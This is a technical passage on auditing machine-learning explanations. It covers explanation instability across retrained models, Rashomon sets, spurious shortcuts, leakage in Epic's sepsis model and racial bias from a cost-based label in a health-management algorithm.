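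That contrast is the most useful result in the study. The study's ranking of attribution methods is unreliable because one of the reported distances is negative and some other entries are not measured changes. The index also depends on units, so the two loan explanations above would score 0.996 if the model's output is expressed as a probability and 0.69 if it is expressed as a percentage.

An explanation can vary with the input and still not depend on the model, which is harder to spot than an explanation that never changes. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of a trained image network layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps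 from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive signals, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network. Such a map can be sharp, plausible and very stable while depending little on what the network has learned.

Passing the check shows only that an explanation depends on the weights in some way. Model A from the copied-variable example predicts $2x_1$. Replacing its weights of 2 and 0 with −0.7 and 1.3 changes the marginal SHAP scores at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ from (2, 0) to (−0.7, 1.3), and the conditional scores from (1, 1) to (0.3, 0.3). Both kinds of score pass, but the conditional scores are the same for model A and model C, which uses only the other copy.

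How much stability an audit needs depends on what the explanation is for. A lender that must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal needs to get the same reasons each time it reruns the program, or at least a list that ends at a clear gap between scores. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a protected attribute can tolerate more variation. The attribute's marginal score, computed over every set of variables, might rise from 0.04 in one run to 0.06 in the next, moving it from fifth place to third. Both runs would still show that the model uses the attribute, because an ignored attribute would score zero.

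## Whether retraining changes which variables the model uses

Retraining a model can produce one that is equally accurate but relies on different variables. Retraining stability is the extent to which such models rely on the same variables. Repeating an explanation of one model does not measure this, because it tests only the explanation method. Retraining stability matters to any team that will update its model after release, and to anyone who reads one model's important variables as facts about the data.

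### The range of reliance among good models

In 2001 Breiman pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well and still explain it differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fisher and colleagues made the idea exact. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well, and a small margin $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is within that margin of the reference model's:

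$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : E[\ell(f(x), y)] \le E[\ell(f_{\text{ref}}(x), y)] + \epsilon\}$$

Model class reliance is the lowest and the highest reliance on a variable among these models:

$$r_{\text{low}} = \min\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}, \qquad r_{\text{high}} = \max\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}$$

This range doesn't depend on which training algorithm picks the model.

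Suppose again that $y = 2x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1, and let $\epsilon = 0.1$. If $x_1$ is the only variable, a model that predicts $\beta x_1$ has an error of $1 + (\beta - 2)^2$, so the good models have weights between about 1.68 and 2.32. Shuffling $x_1$ raises their error by $4\beta$, which is between 6.7 and 9.3. This range is narrow and far from zero, so every good model depends heavily on $x_1$, however the team trains it.

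If we add the copy $x_2$ and allow any non-negative weights, the rise from shuffling $x_1$ can be anything from about 0 to 9.3, because a good model may use either column or both. Accuracy does not determine how much a model relies on $x_1$, so the auditor has to examine the particular model. Shuffling both columns together gives 6.7 to 9.3 again, since every good model needs the information from one column or the other. If the whole range for a variable is close to zero, no good model depends much on it, and the team can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

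Separate ranges don't show the trade-off between the two copies, so Dong and Rudin plot each good model's reliance on all the variables at once. In the copied example, the points run from (8, 0) for model A through (2, 2) for model B to (0, 8) for model C. No good model scores 0 on both variables, although the separate ranges would allow it.

Fisher and colleagues calculated these ranges for COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, using the records of 3,373 defendants and a margin of about 10% of the error. Their reference model's reliance on race and sex together was 1.09, meaning that shuffling both raised its error by 9%. Across all the good models, the range was 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, the reference model's reliance was 2.78 and the range was 1.77 to 3.61. A model that predicts the score nearly as well as the reference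 model could therefore rely much more on race and sex, which someone who saw only the figure of 1.09 might have thought hardly mattered.

The two ranges do not overlap, which supports the conclusion that race and sex are not the dominant factors. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly.

The result also depends on the class of models. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares near-optimal decision trees with a set of good models of several kinds. It scales permutation importance so that 0 means unimportant and 1 means most important. Among the trees, the importance of two variables about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1. For one of them, importance was close to 0 or close to 1 in most trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set.

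### Resampling the data as well

The set of good models (the Rashomon set) can itself change if the data change a little. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 cases. Each sample consisted of 124 cases picked at random with replacement. The number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 among the good models, where 0 means no importance. In another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. A researcher would conclude from the first sample that a good model can do without the variable, but from the second that the variable is essential.

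Their solution is to combine the samples into one distribution of importance for each variable:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Find every good model for that sample.
3. Record the share of those models in which the variable's importance is at most $k$.
4. Repeat with new samples and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of $k$ gives the Rashomon Importance Distribution,

$$RID_j(k) = E_{D}\left[\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_D : \phi_j(f, D) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_D|}\right]$$

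where $D$ is a resampled data set, $\mathcal{R}_D$ is its Rashomon set and $\phi_j$ is any measure of the importance of variable $j$. Suppose one sample has 10 good models, 4 of them with an importance of at most 0.2, and another has 1,000, of which 900 are at or below 0.2. The shares are 0.4 and 0.9, and their average is 0.65. Pooling all 1,010 models would give 0.90, because the second sample would swamp the first.

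The method requires a complete list of the good models. Programs can produce this list for small decision trees but not for neural networks, so an auditor can only train a number of networks and compare them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

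Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying other sources of randomness, such as the data order, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. On tabular data, their feature attributions also generally overlapped least, even though the comparison included only cases where both networks predicted the same class. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. The number of good models therefore doesn't show how much they differ, and an auditor who changes only the data order between training runs could underestimate the variation.

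### Models that differ only under stress

Differences in reliance matter most when they lead to different errors after deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen without any visible difference in testing. In the paper's terms, a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out error. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between these models, so seemingly arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, determine which one the team gets.

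D'Amour and colleagues trained several models that differed only in the random seed, confirmed that they did equally well on held-out data, and then gave them stress tests. A stress test can compare accuracy between groups of cases, such as patients with different skin types. It can measure accuracy on data that differ in a specific way from the training data, such as images from another instrument. It can also alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes when it should not. Models from the same training procedure diverged on these tests in applications to photographs, medical images, language and health records.

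The failure of the second database in the copied example was a stress test of this kind. Models A, B and C behaved differently under it, although their held-out accuracy was identical. If the team had happened to train model A, it would not have noticed the danger.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults built into the training data. The asthma rule is an example of the latter. A model that ignored the pattern would have predicted the records slightly worse, so retraining with new seeds would have produced the same error each time. Large differences between retrained models under a stress test point to underspecification, whereas a similar drop in performance across all of them points to the data. Consistent reliance on a variable across retraining runs is therefore no evidence that the variable is safe to use.

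### Why no single ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads published a theorem about rankings of variables in May 2026, in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They define three properties that a reader might want:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places variable $j$ above variable $k$ whenever the model's importance score for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
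- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.)

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models score some pair of variables in opposite orders. To prove it, suppose that model $f$ scores $j$ above $k$, model $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$, and some ranking has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it must place one variable above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it places them in the same order for $f'$. But to be faithful to $f'$, it must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had placed $k$ first, the same argument would apply to $f$.

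For example, models A and C have marginal SHAP scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so any fixed order is wrong for one of them. An auditor can keep two of the properties by giving each model its own ranking, using one ranking that is wrong for some models, or reporting $x_1$ and $x_2$ as tied.

The proof is short and depends mostly on its premise, which holds when two variables are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and favours neither. Each order of importance is then equally likely. Correlation alone is not enough. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient boosting models on a breast-cancer data set in which the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two variables differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly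 different importance, and its order differed in only 2% of comparisons. In a data set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

*The Attribution Impossibility* misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that attribution scores cannot be both complete (adding up to the model's output relative to a baseline) and linear. SHAP with marginal filling is both. Their theorem limits what can be inferred from such scores about a single model, so it applies even if the model is never retrained.

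### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient boosting models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the seed. They then compared the average absolute SHAP values of every pair of variables with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a data set unstable if the less common order of at least one pair appeared in at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%). Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% for those with 20 or more.

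A single unstable pair is enough to count toward the 68%, so that figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are wrong. In the breast-cancer data, 23% of all pairs were unstable when the test cases stayed the same.

Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would often miss a pair that is only slightly above the threshold. But the rule can also count pairs that are below the threshold. A pair whose order truly reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of appearing reversed in three or more of the 20. If a data set has 20 such pairs and they are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one crosses the threshold. This probably explains part of the very high figure for data sets with many variables.

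The instability comes mainly from retraining, not from sampling error in SHAP. In a control experiment on the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on one neural network with different background samples, and 11% of pairs were unstable. When they trained 20 networks instead, 87% were unstable.

They also trained a small language model, DistilBERT, five times to classify the sentiment of sentences. They measured a word's importance by how much attention it received from the network's other positions. The importance ranking of neighbouring words was unstable for 14.5% of pairs, including "not" and "bad". This is weaker evidence, because attention is a questionable measure of importance, and with five models, a single one that ranks a pair differently is enough to exceed the 10% threshold.

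### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend gives up completeness. The auditor trains $M$ models with different seeds, averages each variable's importance across them, and reports a tie if two averages are too close to separate. For each pair, let $\bar d$ be the average difference between the two scores and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. The auditor reports a tie if

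$$\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96$$

Averaging without allowing ties would not solve the problem, because two variables that are equally important on average will still have slightly different averaged scores. A new set of models will reverse their order half the time, however large $M$ is.

If there is a real difference, a formula gives the number of models needed to find it. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation from one model to the next. The average over $M$ independent models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so if the differences are roughly normally distributed, the chance of getting the order wrong is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 5% when $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma = 1.645$, which gives

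$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the result is 10.8, so the auditor needs 11 models. If the difference is only $0.15\sigma$, as it was for perimeter and area, the auditor needs about 120.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ from five models, which is too few for close pairs. With $\sigma = 1$, the average difference over five models is typically off by 0.45. If the true difference is 0.5, the estimate could easily be 0.95, for which the formula gives about 3 models, or 0.05, for which it gives about 1,000.

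As a general rule, they recommend averaging over at least 25 models. This reduced reversals to below 1% in one simulation, but from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. For perimeter and area, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, probably because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same. The formula for the chance of a wrong order gives about 14% for 50 models.

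*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, explains why the models must be independent. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree uses $x_1$, it removes much of the signal that $x_2$ shares, so later trees are less likely to use $x_2$. A single very large model gave the least reproducible scores of any method in the comparison, although it had as many trees as all the averaged models combined. Averaging raised the stability of the ranking from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast-cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where the ranking was already stable.

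Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step mechanically. The core theorem needs only the premise that two models rank a pair of variables differently. The numerical bounds for particular kinds of model need further axioms, and Lean confirms that the bounds follow from these axioms but doesn't check whether trained models satisfy them. One axiom makes a variable's importance proportional to how often the trees split on it. In the breast-cancer models, the ratio between importance and number of splits typically varied by 35% for the shallowest trees and by about 66% for deeper ones. At a correlation of 0.9, one bound predicts that the variable a boosted model uses first gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other variable in the pair, but the measured ratios were between 1.30 and 2.49.

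### What this means for the model being shipped

An audit before release usually concerns one finished model, and the theorem does not imply that this model's explanation is random. If the auditor computes the scores exactly, model A's marginal scores are (2, 0) every time. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call SHAP audits for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable", because two auditors whose models differ only in the random seed may reach opposite conclusions. Both auditors may be right, since they examined different models. The theorem also concerns whether a proxy ranks above a variable correlated with it, and an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the proxy at all doesn't need that ranking.

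The theorem does matter once the team retrains the model. Suppose $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is a district score that matches it exactly. An auditor correctly finds that model A ignores the district score, and the lender releases the model. Six months later, the lender retrains and gets model C, which uses only the district score. The first audit doesn't apply to model C, so the lender needs either a new audit after each retraining or evidence from many training runs that the finding doesn't change.

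People who receive explanations will also notice when retraining changes which variables a model uses. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income variables and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason differed depending on the model. Each reason could still correctly describe the model it came from.

Averaging the scores across models would give each applicant one reason, but it might not be the reason for the decision. The average of the scores for models A and C is (1, 1), which matches neither model's scores. An average can also hide a serious fault. If a protected attribute scores 0 in 24 models and 0.5 in the one the lender ships, its average over all 25 is 0.02. The auditor should therefore explain the shipped model from its own scores and report the variation between models separately.

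Averages and ranges of a variable's importance across retrained models are the right evidence for claims about the data, such as which measurements indicate cancer or what drives loan defaults. If a scientist trains only one model on the breast-cancer data and reports that perimeter matters more than area, that ranking is due to the random seed.

If the range is wide, a team that finds an unwanted dependence in its own model can also look for an equally accurate alternative before release, and then audit that one. In the COMPAS analysis, for example, the lower limit of 1.00 for race and sex suggests that some model predicts the score nearly as well without relying on either.

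## When a predictive variable is the wrong one to rely on

A variable can predict well, keep its rank through every rerun and retraining, and still be one the model should not use. Five faults can cause this, and each needs its own test and repair.

A spurious cue predicts the label in the data at hand but has no meaningful connection with what the label stands for, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves mostly on images of sick patients. Leakage is the use of information that would not be available, or would not mean the same, when the prediction is needed. For example, a lender that decides on a loan in March can't know about a payment in June. An association created by past treatment or policy is real in the records but lasts only as long as people keep acting as they did. In one set of hospital records, asthma predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia because patients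 with asthma received more intensive care. A proxy for a protected trait may predict the outcome well, but there are legal or moral objections to using it. If the label measures the wrong thing, the model predicts something other than what its users want to know, even if every variable is reasonable.

| Fault | Would a list of important variables show it? | Would rerunning or retraining flag it? | What can expose it |
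|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Yes, if the cue has its own column and the reader knows what it is | No | Data from a place where the cue no longer matches the label |
| Leakage | Partly: the variable is there, but not the time of its recording | No | Cutting off the data at the moment of prediction |
| Association created by treatment or policy | Partly: the variable is there, but not the reason it predicts | No | Someone who knows how people handled past cases, or data from a different policy |
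| Proxy for a protected trait | Partly: the proxy is there under its own name | Rarely: rankings may change if several proxies share the information | Predicting the trait from the other variables, and comparing groups |
| Label that measures the wrong thing | No | No | A second measure of the outcome |

One model can have several of these faults at once.

### A shortcut that looks predictive and stable

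Suppose a scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at hospital A but in only 50% at hospital B, which is no better than chance. A true clinical sign agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases at both hospitals. Half the patients at each hospital are sick. The mark and the sign err independently of each other, and each errs equally often in sick and healthy patients. For 1,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers are as follows.

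| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and sign both right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the mark right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the sign right | 40 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |

The mark and the sign conflict for 230 patients at hospital A, and the mark is right for 190 of them. The most accurate model at A therefore follows the mark whenever the two conflict, so its predictions always match the mark. It is right for 95% of patients at A and 50% at B. A model that used only the sign would be right for 80% at both.

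An audit at hospital A would find nothing unstable. Shuffling the mark reduces accuracy from 95% to 50%, while shuffling the sign has no effect. Retraining on new patients from A gives the same model, and accuracy on a held-out test at A is again 95%. An auditor who sees a column named "scanner mark" at the top of the list may realise from common sense alone that something is wrong. In an image, the mark is only a few pixels, which the auditor would have to recognise as a scanner mark.

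The audit can look even more reassuring if the model outputs a probability. The best such model at hospital A uses both variables. It gives a 98.7% probability of disease when both indicate disease and 82.6% when only the mark does. For a patient with both, the marginal SHAP scores are about 0.41 for the mark and 0.08 for the clinical sign. The sign has a positive score, as a doctor would hope, but it never moves the prediction across 50%. At hospital B, only 20% of patients with the mark but not the sign are sick, yet the model still gives them 82.6%.

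### Leaving out a site or a period

The most direct test is to try the model in another environment. If the records come from several hospitals, the auditor can train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital. In the example, the model trained at A scores 50% at B, while the model trained at B learns the sign and scores 80% at A.

The result for each left-out hospital needs to be reported separately, because an average can hide a failure. With four hospitals like A, one like B, and equal numbers of patients at each, the mark still predicts better than the sign in the training set when any hospital like A is left out. The model therefore relies on the mark and scores 95% on the left-out hospital. It scores 50% when B is left out, but the average over the five tests is still 86%. Adding data from B to the training set does not necessarily remove the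 shortcut, because the mark predicts better than the sign as long as more than two-thirds of the patients come from hospitals like A.

Each round of this procedure trains a new model, so the procedure tests the training method. The team will usually deploy a model trained on all the sites, and that model needs to be tested on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training.

Lower accuracy at a new site doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the patients there may be harder to diagnose. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on a certain cue can train a second model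 without it and compare the two. At hospital B, the model without the mark would score 30 points higher than the original, and differences in patients could not explain that gap because both models would be tested on the same ones.

If all the data come from one site, the auditor can split them by time, training the model on earlier cases and testing it on later ones. This exposes a cue that stopped working between the two periods, perhaps because the hospital replaced its scanner, but not one that worked throughout.

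### Checking whether the relation is constant

A more precise test looks at the relation between a variable and the label, and asks whether it is the same in every environment. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction in 2016. For a set of variables $S$, the hypothesis is that

$$P_e(y \mid x_S) = P_{e'}(y \mid x_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

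which says that people with the same values of these variables have the same chance of each outcome wherever they are. The method tests every possible set, keeps the sets that pass, and returns only the variables that belong to all of them:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

The direct causes of an outcome should keep producing it in the same way when other things change. If they do, the set of true causes fails a 5% test at most 5% of the time. Whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can contain only true causes. So, with a probability of at least 95%, every variable returned is a direct cause. The basic version assumes that the environments don't act directly on the outcome and that no unmeasured factor influences both the outcome and its causes.

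| Information used | Chance of disease at A | Chance of disease at B | Constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Sign present | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Mark present | 95% | 50% | No |
| Sign and mark both present | 98.7% | 80% | No |

The check correctly rejects every set that contains the mark. It accepts the set containing only the sign, but it also accepts the empty set, so the full method, which returns only the variables common to all accepted sets, returns none. That is the correct result for a method that looks for causes, because the sign is an effect of the disease. But a hospital can diagnose people using variables that aren't causes, so an auditor would use the individual checks and ignore the intersection.

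The checks can also wrongly flag a good symptom. Suppose that at a third hospital only 20% of patients are sick, and the sign again agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of both sick and healthy patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 sick ones and 160 healthy ones have the sign, so the chance of disease given the sign is 50%, down from 80% at hospital A, even though nothing is wrong with the sign. When a variable results from the disease, the auditor should instead check how often sick patients have it and how often healthy patients do. Those rates are the same at all three hospitals for the sign, but not for the mark.

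Passing may also mean the test had too few cases to detect a difference. If the chance of disease given the mark were 95% at one hospital and 90% at another, a comparison of 100 marked patients from each would miss the difference roughly three times in four.

### Tracking shifts with the population stability index

Checking a relation requires labels, which can take years to arrive for a loan. Lenders therefore also track whether the variables themselves have shifted, often with the population stability index (PSI). The auditor divides a variable's range into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin in the training data, $p_b$, with the share in the new data, $q_b$:

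$$PSI = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

The index is 0 when the shares are identical. If half the applicants used to be homeowners and 70% are now, it is $0.2\ln(0.7/0.5) - 0.2\ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17$. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are unimportant and those above 0.25 are large. The result depends on the choice of bins, and an empty bin makes the formula undefined unless the auditor adds a small number to that bin.

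The index would not detect the failure at hospital B. The mark appears on half the images at both hospitals, so its PSI is 0, and so is the sign's. The share of patients whom the model classifies as sick doesn't change either. The hospitals differ only in which patients have the mark. An auditor without labels could still notice this by tracking how often the mark and the sign agree, but would have to know to track that pair. They agree for 77% of patients at A and 50% at B, which gives a PSI of 0.33.

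A large PSI can also be harmless. If many more patients at a new hospital have the clinical sign because more of them are sick, the PSI rises, but the sign is still as informative as before.

### Stable rankings over years in the CredWise credit study

Comparing explanations between years seems to offer another test. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained boosted decision trees on 1,119,699 loans that the American company Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016, then used 169,300 loans from 2017 for validation and 56,311 from 2018 for the final test. The AUC was 0.709 on the 2017 loans and 0.711 on the 2018 loans.

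Tiwari ranked the model's 18 variables by average absolute SHAP value for 2017 and again for 2018. The correlation between the rankings was 0.9959, which with 18 variables means that only two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The top five variables were the same in both years, as were nine of the top ten and all of the top 15. Yet the distributions of some variables had shifted considerably since the training period. The PSI for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, and the PSI for the interest rate rose from 0.07 to 0.15. For the other ten variables with published values, it stayed below 0.1.

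The high correlation is weak evidence that the variables are still worth relying on, because Tiwari explained the same fixed model twice, and a fixed model keeps using what it learned to use. The model in the hospital example would give identical rankings at A and B, with the mark first in both, even though its accuracy fell to 50%. The steady AUC is better evidence, but it measures only how well the model ranks borrowers. The model's probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.1273 in 2018, barely better than the 0.1327 from giving every borrower that year's average default rate. Tiwari could have tested whether the variables' relation to default had changed by training a separate model on each year and comparing the two, or by comparing default rates in the two years among borrowers with similar values.

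The 2018 loans may also be an unusual sample. The data set contains only loans that had ended in full repayment or default, and Lending Club's loans normally ran for three or five years. Most of the 2018 loans in it had therefore probably ended early, which would help explain why there are only a third as many as in 2017.

Before training, Tiwari removed one variable, the amount of the borrower's last payment, because it reflects repayments made after the lender issues the loan. A split by time would not have exposed this leak, because borrowers who default stop paying whatever the year, so the variable would have predicted default very well in 2018 too.

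The highest-ranked variables may have a related problem. The interest rate had one of the five largest average SHAP values in 2018, and lenders set it partly from their own estimate of the risk. In a separate experiment, adding the interest rate, the monthly payment and the lender's risk grade raised the AUC from 0.699 to 0.720. Using these variables is legitimate if the model reviews loans after the lender has priced them, but a model that helps set the price can't use the interest rate because it doesn't exist yet.

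### What the tests assume about the environments

All these comparisons need an environment in which the fault shows. Ten hospitals that use the same scanner in the same way provide no more evidence about the scanner's mark than one hospital does. The auditor should choose environments where a suspected cue is likely to differ, such as a hospital with other equipment, and include one that resembles the place where the model will be used.

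Each environment also needs enough outcomes. *Machine learning-assisted prognostic model for mortality in ICU patients with culture-confirmed Klebsiella pneumoniae infection* describes a 2026 single-centre study with 122 deaths. The researchers considered testing on later admissions, but they decided that the result would be too unstable to trust because it would rest on fewer than 50 deaths. They planned a new study with patients from at least three other intensive-care units.

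The label must also mean the same thing everywhere. If one hospital tests more people for a disease than another, the relation between symptoms and recorded diagnoses will differ even if the disease behaves the same way at both.

Comparing environments does not reveal a fault that is the same in all of them, as the asthma pattern may be. Leakage and badly chosen labels often cause faults of this kind, as two well-documented medical cases show.

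### Leakage: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes during a patient's stay. It was meant to warn doctors early, because prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. But its input variables included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, in which case a rise in the score after the order adds no new information.

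*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had begun to act. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. It took the highest score in each stay before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis.

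| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Once Kamran and colleagues excluded everything after the first order, the model did no better than guessing.

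Kamran and colleagues offer as a hypothesis that the model relied on antibiotic orders, though people often retell their result as proof. Moving the cut-off to the blood-culture order reduced the AUC to 0.53, a larger drop than with a cut-off at any other single type of order, and doctors typically order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model less information. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first treatment-related order and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

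To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop comes from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 or so may come from its use of doctors' behaviour. This division is rough because the models differ in other ways. Scoring each stay by its highest value may also have lowered the Epic model's AUC, because a patient without sepsis could have days to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours. Blanking out the antibiotic variable and recomputing the scores would be a more direct test, but it requires access to the model.

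Antibiotic orders could have appeared on a list of important variables without alarming anybody, since patients on antibiotics tend to have infections. Testing at other hospitals would not have exposed the problem either. Kamran and colleagues note that studies elsewhere had found strong performance when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The useful test restricted the data to what the model would have had while a warning could still help.

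Epic disputed the wider conclusion. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings that it benefited patients. A warning system could help some hospitals even if its scores usually rise late, for example by prompting staff to finish a treatment a doctor has begun.

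The model's label was also questionable. A member of the 2021 research team, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A better definition would still leave open when the warning should come. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. A model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 time may therefore be predicting a moment when treatment should already have begun.

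Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUC before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the team counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, which is what an auditor would hope to see after a leak is fixed. The sites still needed very different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, with a score of 14 at one and 37 at another. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the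 old one.

The new test may also be circular. A patient counts as having sepsis under these criteria only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics, and the model was already sending alerts during the study. An alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it is counted as predicting. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates with those from before the new version, and found no significant change. But the old version had also been sending alerts, so the comparison would not reveal any effect that both versions share.

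### The wrong label: health cost as a measure of health need

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such system, using its inputs, predictions and objective, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

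At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. The model did not use race as an input. It had learned to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, those costs averaged \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for White patients.

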